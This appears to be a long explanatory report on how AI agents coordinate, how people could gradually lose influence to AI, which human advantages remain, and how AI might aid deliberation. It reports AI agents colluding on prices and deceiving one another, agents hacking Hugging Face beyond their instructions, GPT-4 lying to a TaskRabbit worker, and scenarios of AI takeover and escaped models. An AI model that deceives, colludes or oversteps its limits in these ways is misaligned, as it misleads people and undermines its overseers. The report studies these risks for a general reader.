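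Sharing a limited resource is harder than keeping prices high. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five AI agents fish from a lake holding 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever remained at the end of each month doubled, up to the original 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, which is less than the 60 they would take in the third. Across this and two similar tasks, the best of 15 models sustained the resource for a full year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

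Those models are now old, but greater ability doesn't remove the problem. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* describes a hypothetical case in which competing AI booking services reserve more restaurant tables than their users need. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Although each system does its job well, the fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. Anthropic saw something similar in 2026 when agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

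AI agents do much better when they only have to agree and none of them loses by it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired agents from groups of 24 to 200 and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Whole groups settled on one name, even though the agents remembered only their own recent rounds and did not know that they belonged to a larger group. Small sets of agents that kept using a different name could sometimes get everyone else to switch to it, so agents that agree this easily may also be easy to lead.

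### When a team beats a single agent

Even AI agents that share a goal can do worse together than one of them would alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a December 2025 paper by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. Teams with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents can split into separate questions. But every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the last.

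Anthropic also found that teams do best when the work divides easily. It gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 pieces of software. The team found 266 flaws, while copies working separately found 21. But the team processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in places the separate copies hadn't been told to look. After adjusting for both differences, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using them together would find more than using either alone.

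Teams of agents had more trouble building a computer game together, and all the games they made were bad. Older models often made changes that conflicted with one another and then abandoned them. Some newer ones avoided conflict by hardly touching each other's work. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model Anthropic tried, shared a lot of its work and still combined most of it.

Tasks that require pooling information are the best test of whether AI groups share a weakness that psychologists know well in human groups. Suppose four managers must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of the first candidate, and each knows a different strength of the second. The second candidate has four strengths to the first's three, but each manager knows only one of those four and so starts out preferring the first. They will choose correctly only if each shares what the others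 don't know and they listen to one another.

When Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems like this, the groups chose correctly between 17 and 36 per cent of the time with most models, and about 85 per cent with Mythos 5. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In a 2012 review of 65 studies, Li Lu and colleagues found that groups of people were about eight times less likely to find the right answer when their members held different facts than when everyone had all of them. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the best AI groups may already pool information better than human groups do, though most of the models Anthropic tested clearly had the same weakness as people.

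### Agents from rival developers

The July agents had nearly everything that makes coordination easy. They were almost identical and wanted the same information. They could divide the work and exchange messages freely, and many thought they had nothing to lose. Agents from rival developers can also exchange messages and divide work, but they usually act for people with competing interests and can't inspect one another's code.

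The best evidence on how AI systems behave comes from *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Zeyuan Li and colleagues, 2026), which MINT summarises. Thirteen models from several developers ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, with instructions only to run them profitably. The researchers classed 12.6 per cent of the models' 2,583 emails as deceptive, manipulative, threatening or collusive. About a fifth of these, roughly 70 emails, were collusive. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a price list to Google's Gemini 3 Pro and wrote, "Would you be open to aligning pricing?"

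The agents weren't reliable partners. About 65 per cent of the flagged emails contained claims that the simulation's records contradicted. When agents promised each other money or goods, they kept 57 per cent of the promises in flagged emails and only 32 per cent of those in other emails. More capable models were no more or less prone to this behaviour. Rates varied much more between versions of one developer's models than between developers, so an agent couldn't have judged another's honesty by its developer.

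AI systems from rival developers therefore seem able to collude when they all gain from it, deal with each other repeatedly, and can easily see cheating, as with prices. There is much less reason to expect them to form a broad alliance against people, because that would require trust among systems that often deceive one another. However, the July incident shows that copies of one model can easily trust each other.

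Competing companies may use agents from the same developer, however. If five competing banks all rely on the same model, their agents will be as alike as those that attacked Hugging Face, even though the banks want different things. In Anthropic's experiment, copies with conflicting assignments fought at first, but copies of Mythos 5 nearly always made peace, often by stopping and asking a human to decide. Copies that are good at settling their differences could also do so without asking a human.

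## Could people lose influence without being outwitted?

AI systems could leave people with little say over their own society just by doing their jobs well, without ever lying to anyone or forming an alliance. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this loss of influence would not require any sudden leap in AI's abilities.

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or shop elsewhere. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and a newspaper needs readers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because institutions have always needed them.

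David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". States that needed skilled workers and large armies had good reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictatorship needs people to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. A coup in Moscow collapsed in August 1991 after Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, which robots would probably have done if ordered.

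Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy. If AI did most of the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and people without wages would have less influence over what companies make.

In culture, the need for human followers limits how harmful an idea can be. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members have no children, dwindled from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful. An idea that AI systems passed on to one another could outlive its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies later readily produced the same character. The cultural part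 of the argument is the least developed. Sydney did little harm, and companies now train their models not to imitate it.

People usually expect one institution to correct another. If companies stop paying wages, the state can redistribute their profits, and if the state ignores its citizens, voters can replace the government. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI makes all these institutions less dependent on people at the same time, and that companies can spend the profits from replacing workers on lobbying against limits. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit complains that critics play a shell game, always expecting some other institution to do the hard part.

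### When the taxes come from AI

Suppose a state collects £80 billion a year in taxes on the wages of ten million workers, and £4 billion from each of five AI firms. AI then takes over most of the work. Wage taxes fall to £20 billion, but each firm now pays £20 billion:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | £100bn | £120bn |
| Loss if every worker strikes for a year | £80bn | £20bn |
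| Loss if one AI firm leaves the country | £4bn | £20bn |
| Gain from training that raises wages by 10 per cent | £8bn | £2bn |

The state is richer than before, but a single firm can now threaten as much of its revenue as ten million workers can. If the training costs £6 billion a year, the state used to make a net gain of £2 billion a year from it and now makes a net loss of £4 billion. A government that cared only about its budget would cancel it. Voters could still insist on the training, which the state can easily afford, but the finance ministry would no longer support them.

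Redistribution would replace people's income without making the state depend on them again. If the state used AI taxes to pay all ten million people £6,000 a year, a government could threaten to stop paying those who opposed it. Duvenaud also expects people who live on such payments to campaign constantly for a larger share, which would give governments a reason to limit their influence.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to act before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax would replace lost revenue, but it would also make the state depend on AI firms for money, and that dependence is why the state in the example came to need its workers less.

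### What oil states suggest

Political scientists call a state that lives mainly off income such as oil revenue a *rentier state*. It has less need to tax its citizens, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families. *Token Taxes* claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. They are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but have little influence.

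Researchers disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time with data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that this might be true of the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit. They argue that governments in developing countries then captured that profit, and that since about 1980 oil wealth has made transitions to democracy less likely. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross sees robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can also help democracy, because rich people have less to fear from elections when the state doesn't need to tax them.

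Ross found that oil money helps dictatorships survive, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that democracies will decay. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. Venezuela was also a democracy during the oil boom of the 1970s but has since become authoritarian. There is therefore stronger evidence that oil money stops people from gaining political rights than that it takes away rights they already have.

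The analogy with oil may also understate the danger. Even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police, run its ministries and do nearly all its other work, but AI might be able to do much of that. In countries without large AI firms, governments would lose wage taxes and gain little in return if the profits go abroad, as oil profits once did.

### Companies that can do without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition between companies could have a similar result. In his story, companies adopt software that manages staff and makes profitable decisions, and those that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies supply one another with materials, buildings and power, and trade so fast that they stop waiting for human banks. Goods become so cheap that nobody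 can show in court that consumers have suffered. Countries with looser rules for these companies boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

Eventually even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, shutting down this *production web* would mean a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. The web then uses up resources that people need to survive. *TASRA* (2023), by Critch and Stuart Russell, includes the same story in a classification of risks from AI.

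People can lose influence without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 95 of 100 equally large companies keep people in charge and grow by 2 per cent a year, while the other five let AI make their decisions and grow by 20 per cent. After about 18 years, the five produce as much as the other 95 together.

Refusing to delegate to AI is a collective action problem. A company that keeps human managers bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit of an economy that still needs people. Duvenaud expects that putting a human surgeon in charge will seem irresponsible once machines perform surgery more safely. A patient who insisted on one would risk their life and hardly slow automation. Voters who want strict limits on AI face the same problem, because their country would give up growth and military strength while its rivals carried on.

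All this assumes that organisations gain by delegating work to AI, but they don't always. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, but a year later it was hiring people again because quality had suffered. As long as people do a job better than AI, competition gives companies a reason to keep employing them.

Critics also asked how companies whose AI systems follow instructions could end up working against everyone. Critch answers that each company can satisfy the people it deals with well enough for them to let it continue, while the combined effect is something none of them wanted, as already happens with pollution.

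### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI does well at goals that are quick and easy to measure, because it can pursue them by trial and error. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find out which persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob has no such test for whether Alice would help create the society he wants. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime either by preventing burglaries or by making them harder to report.

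AI would make every police force, company and ministry much better at improving its figures, and Christiano expects those figures to become worse measures of what people cared about. Officials could correct the measures for a while, but this would eventually become too complicated for them. He thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer. Some countries might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily, so stopping is also a collective action problem.

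The AI systems in this story do deceive people, but they do it without conspiring, because they have learned that it works. The second half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that do seek influence. They make themselves useful until a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, gives them the chance to turn on people. Duvenaud thinks the gradual and sudden routes could combine. In that scenario, people slowly lose their connection to the state until much of the military is automated, and then there is a coup or something like it.

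### Would nobody object?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating people as onlookers. Every feedback loop in these scenarios makes matters worse, but real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters struck in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. He also thinks the United States, the European Union and China are too different for a single worldwide outcome to be likely.

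The British government sent thousands of troops against the machine-breaking textile workers, and the machines stayed. But Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to Swing riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, although not to the labourers who had rioted. Unrest helped because the people in power feared it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and policing could remove that fear by stopping protests before they grow. Jedlička thinks they assume this too easily.

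Shareholders can object more directly, by replacing a company's managers. Some critics therefore expect AI to concentrate power in owners or dictators rather than take it from everyone. They argue that if AI companies make enormous profits, somebody receives the money and can decide what to do with it, and they ask how that person would lose control. One of the paper's authors replied that shareholders already have little idea what their companies do, and that an owner who stopped a harmful practice would lose business to competitors who continued it.

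That explains why the harm might continue, but not how the owners would lose their wealth. In an answer quoted in Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, but a huge new source of wealth appeared and most of it went to others. But the industrialists who replaced them were still people. Unless AI systems come to control property in practice, the critics' outcome seems more likely, in which most people would still lose influence, but to other people.

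### Would loyal AI advisers help?

Duvenaud calls AI that faithfully serves individuals the biggest reason for hope, because it could warn people that they were losing influence and help them respond. But an adviser loyal to one household on the potholed lane would still recommend not paying for repairs. It could also draft a contract binding all ten households and negotiate it at almost no cost, and loyal AI may help most by arranging agreements like this.

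Governments and companies might not let people have such advisers. Nearly everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but a government might also forbid it to help them organise an effective protest. Kulveit adds that powerful companies and governments are likely to build the most capable systems, so ordinary people can't assume that those systems will work for them. By the time those systems exist, weaker AI will already have changed these institutions' goals.

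People can also lose influence while working with an AI assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that workers will have to compete with human–AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person is still nominally doing it.

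Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of property. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them would give up income that others could take. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broadly accepts their argument and knows of no good solution either.

### Do people lose their rights when nobody needs them?

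Several groups have lost economic or military importance but kept their political rights. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2 per cent, but farmers still vote and receive large subsidies. Retired people do little paid work but are among the most influential voters in many democracies. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and France and Germany followed decades later, but young men kept the vote in all three countries.

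Rights can outlast the need that helped to create them. But groups such as pensioners and farmers lived among people whom the state still needed. Pensioners have working children, workers expect to retire, and farmers' children found other jobs. No precedent shows what happens when the state needs hardly anyone. Indigenous peoples in North America offer a grimmer comparison, since settlers mostly wanted their land rather than their labour, and took it. The comparison is limited, though, because they had no votes in the settlers' governments to protect them.

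*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) questions the argument's starting point, Kulveit and colleagues' description of today's institutions as fairly well aligned with what people want, and suggests that proposed remedies may depend on its accuracy. Kulveit and colleagues do say that institutions satisfy people's preferences only in part, and Duvenaud goes further, calling human control over states already very weak. If he is right, people have less influence to lose, but also less to use in stopping the decline.

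### Signs to watch

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of income, which they say has been around 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century. A narrower official measure, which covers only US businesses outside farming, fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of the decline happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, before modern AI, so the figure alone can't show that AI is displacing people.

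Tax revenue is a more direct test of the rentier-state argument. In the 2025 financial year, the US federal government got more than 80 per cent of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes and about 9 per cent from corporate income tax. Some of the individual income tax comes from investment income rather than wages, but the government still depends mainly on people who work.

What people read matters more for culture than what AI writes. The marketing company Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new articles on the web, but that people had written 86 per cent of the articles in Google's search results. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had serious potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but such conversations were becoming more common, and users tended to rate them highly.

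No government appears to publish the share of its decisions that it makes without human review. Britain has a public register of the algorithmic tools its departments use, but the register doesn't count decisions. Even a high share would not prove that people couldn't take those decisions back. A better sign of lost influence might be how long people take to overturn automated decisions that are wrong. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income figures to demand money from welfare recipients, mostly without an official checking the calculation. The software was far simpler than modern AI, but the government did not concede in court until November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The following year it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

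## Which human advantages do not depend on being smarter or faster?

In April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea. MacArthur was among the most celebrated strategists of his day, but Truman didn't have to outthink him, because the troops obeyed whoever held the command and Truman could give it to someone else.

People might keep some advantages over AI systems, however clever or fast those systems become. People own the land, power plants and chips, command the armies, hold official posts, and know a great deal that nobody has written down. Besides intelligence, an AI system needs resources and authority, which are mostly for people to grant or refuse.

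### Chips, electricity and the people who keep them running

An AI system runs on machines that somebody else owns. A model made of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, needs at least eight 141-gigabyte chips to hold it in memory. That takes a specialised server costing several hundred thousand dollars. A copy that escaped onto the internet couldn't do much on people's laptops, so it would have to rent or hijack servers like this one.

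The hardware that AI runs on also breaks. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and faulty hardware caused most of them. Software restarted the training after nearly all of them, but people still had to replace the broken parts. Making new chips requires even more human work. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones, and a new chip factory takes years to build. An AI system that got rid of people before it could replace their labour would soon stop running.

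Hacking can partly make up for a lack of physical presence, because an attacker can operate other people's equipment remotely. In December 2015 hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored the power within six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Their physical access was enough only because the companies had kept manual controls and staff who knew how to use them.

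### Hired hands and robots

An AI system can pay people to do physical work that it can't do itself. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight and, with some help from researchers, got the worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

People can also arrange serious crimes from a distance by paying others to commit them. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. Their leader, Dylan Earl, had been in touch with Russia's Wagner Group over the messaging app Telegram. But police caught the men, and a court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison. Criminals working for an AI system would also risk being caught and could give the system away, so it might do better to hire people for lawful jobs that each look harmless. Even then, power stations and chip factories depend on millions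 of people who turn up every day and could stop working.

Robots would remove AI's dependence on people for physical work, but there aren't nearly enough of them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, and most are arms fixed to a factory floor. At that growth rate, the world would have a billion robots in about 62 years, or in less than eight if the number doubled every year.

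Robots are becoming more capable. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. If each step of a twenty-step job had that success rate, and the robot couldn't correct its mistakes, it would finish the job 44 per cent of the time. General-purpose language models do worse. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid that month, the best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

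### Authority that comes with an office

The law generally treats software as property, so an AI system can't own a house, sign a contract in its own name or become a judge. Governments have also reserved some decisions for people. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

There may be ways round the law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law might already let someone set up a company, put a program in charge and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt this, but a company with one cooperative human director would work almost as well.

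People are more likely to give authority away, though, either because delegating is useful or because their rivals have done it. They may also keep the authority but stop exercising it. In March 2003 the crew of an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the battery's computer classified the plane as an enemy missile. The crew had the authority to hold fire but little time to discover the error. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that human approval protects people only if the reviewers have enough information, competence and time, and can refuse in practice.

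### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy relies on knowledge of particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. No central planner could collect such knowledge in time, because it changes constantly and millions of people each hold a little of it.

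Some knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had personal contact with a laboratory whose laser already worked.

Hayek was arguing against a single planner, however. Copies of an AI model in thousands of warehouses could learn local conditions as employees do and share what they learned. People also write down some of what they know when they ask a chatbot for help. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that a system that learned efficiently could gain a lot of social knowledge from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. It would learn less about work that people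 do with their hands and seldom discuss.

### Work that thinking cannot hurry

Suppose a power station takes 20 weeks to design and 80 weeks to build. A planner that thought infinitely fast would save only the 20 weeks. If thinking makes up a share *p* of a project and AI does it *s* times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. When *p* is 0.2, the result can never exceed 1.25. Even if thinking were 90 per cent of the work, the project could go at most ten times as fast.

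The formula assumes that the physical work stays the same, but a better planner might need fewer experiments or run more at once. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The AI Futures Project attributes the delay to the amount of data today's AI needs, and concludes that future systems could need much less. A hostile system could also choose a plan that involves almost no physical work, such as breaking into computers or moving money. The physical world would slow it most if it needed to build something.

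### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combine several of these points into a general theory in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and one that will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people have gained it through technology rather than better brains.

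They separate four stages that others often run together. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title, gives an example of each, along with a way to measure it and what slows it down:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Making products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Able models are often unreliable |
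| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Factories went through the last stage when they adopted electricity. Around 1900, two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't pass half until about 1920. Owners gained most after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

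Mistakes slow the adoption of AI most where their consequences are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. The guide also repeats two predictions that can test the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI not to meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction has held so far, since the best AI and professional teams were level on Metaculus in summer 2026. The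 second looks less secure because, in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI raised charitable donations by three times as much as professional canvassers did, although giving a few pence to charity is a small sacrifice.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the view that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the wish to protect existing institutions from change. If slow clinical trials stop AI from speeding up medicine, for instance, they want to know whether the trials could be made faster without becoming less safe. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

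They now put measuring progress towards AI that automates AI research first on their research agenda, though the 2025 essay barely discussed the subject. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written for them.

### How far use trails ability

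The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share on this measure rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026.

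Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the bureau's survey and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 per cent of those with fewer than five. Because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October, so later figures may not be comparable.

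Firms that use AI often use it lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The consultancy McKinsey found in August 2026 that 37 per cent of companies saw some effect on operating profit, no more than in its previous survey.

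Gallup similarly found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 per cent used it daily. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how they collaborate.

The best AI agents can finish some tasks that take an expert a week, so people are clearly using AI for less than it can do. This gap gives institutions time, and it means that most organisations could still manage without AI. But average use may matter less than what the heaviest users do.

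### Adopters who do not wait

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis tools, but a study it cites found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Benefits are already concentrated among a few users. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that the 9 per cent of workers who save at least eight hours a week with AI account for more than half of all the hours saved.

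AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If AI companies can use their own models to build better ones, slow adoption by dentists and accountants makes no difference. The companies know the technology, face little regulation and don't have to persuade a customer before using it.

This is a good answer to the adoption figures, but it doesn't eliminate the other advantages. AI research needs chips for experiments, and the evidence that agents do badly at open-ended research also applies inside the companies. A company that did build a superintelligence would still need permits, electricity and customers. The AI Futures Project expects the superintelligence to overcome such obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. To do so, it would have to outmanoeuvre institutions or convince officials that they would benefit.

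### What a takeover would have to get past

Sienicki and Sienicki ask what would have to go wrong before an AI system acting on its own could cause an irreversible catastrophe. They describe six barriers, and stress that a disaster could bypass some or break several at once. They don't sort the barriers by who has to maintain them, but this largely determines which ones depend on collective action:

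| Barrier | How it could fail | Who has to maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does what its developer intended | Training rewards the wrong behaviour | Its developer |
| Tests reveal dangerous abilities | Tests miss them, or managers ignore the results | Its developer, ideally with outside testers |
| Limits on access contain the model | Staff widen its access because this is convenient | Every organisation that uses it |
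| Rules prevent unsafe use | Companies go ahead because they expect rivals to | Governments and rival companies together |
| People stop the system once harm begins | Other copies carry on, or essential services need it | Often many organisations at once |
| People survive and recover | Backups depend on the systems that failed | Partly no one, because people live all over the world |

Some of these barriers failed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still stop the agents without anyone else's agreement because it was running them.

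Like the ten AI reviewers that always decide alike, the six barriers give less protection than their number suggests if the same fault can break them all. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each barrier has a 30 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, all six fail in about one case in 1,400. If a single fault breaks all six in 10 per cent of cases, perhaps because every check relies on the same AI model, total failure is more than 100 times as likely.

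### Barriers that hold without an agreement

Scarce hardware protects people by default, since nobody has to cooperate for chips to be hard to make. But this protection is weakening, because AI companies are buying chips as fast as they can and better methods get more out of each one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls 64-fold in four years. Governments could keep hardware scarce by limiting production or sales, but that protection would then depend on an agreement that each of them might gain by breaking.

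AI systems' dependence on human labour will also continue by default until there are enough capable robots. Their lack of legal rights will continue by default too, and slow legislatures help preserve it, because any veto player who can block a law that restrains AI can also block one that lets AI systems own property.

These barriers are strongest against a system that tries to seize power while people still oppose it. They do much less to stop people from gradually handing over decisions, because a system that people have chosen to rely on already has chips, electricity and permission to act.

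## Can AI help human institutions keep up?

Institutions that are falling behind AI could also use it to speed themselves up, though how much time it saves depends on which stage of a decision is slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* gives the example of the American rules on who gets a donated kidney. The national transplant network began reviewing its rules in 2003, and new ones took effect in December 2014, after years of argument about how to weigh a patient's age against their time on the waiting list. AI could have summarised the public comments overnight, but it couldn't have settled how much an old person's extra years of life count compared with a young person's.

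AI can help most directly with noticing problems, because this often means reading more than people have time for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that after its agents' first problematic behaviour in July, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had carried out the hack. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents had reasoned openly about going beyond their instructions, so a monitor reading along might have raised the alarm within hours. AI can also help people form judgements. Its forecasts are now about as good as the best human ones and much cheaper, so a ministry could get forecasts for a hundred options instead of three, though it would still have to choose between them.

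### A machine for finding common ground

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether AI can help people agree, in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They built the "Habermas Machine" at Google DeepMind and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

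People in groups of about five each spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated these predictions as votes and showed the group the most successful drafts. Members then ranked the drafts themselves, criticised the winner in writing, and ranked new drafts that took their criticisms into account. Each question took about 15 minutes.

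The voting rule has to handle nearly identical drafts. Suppose three of five members favour one position, and the model words it in three slightly different ways. If everyone voted only for their favourite draft, those three could each choose a different version, and a statement that only the other two liked would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine uses a ranked voting rule that prevents this.

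The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. Mediators earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's in 56 per cent of comparisons. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries. The machine's statements were about 20 per cent longer, but group members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

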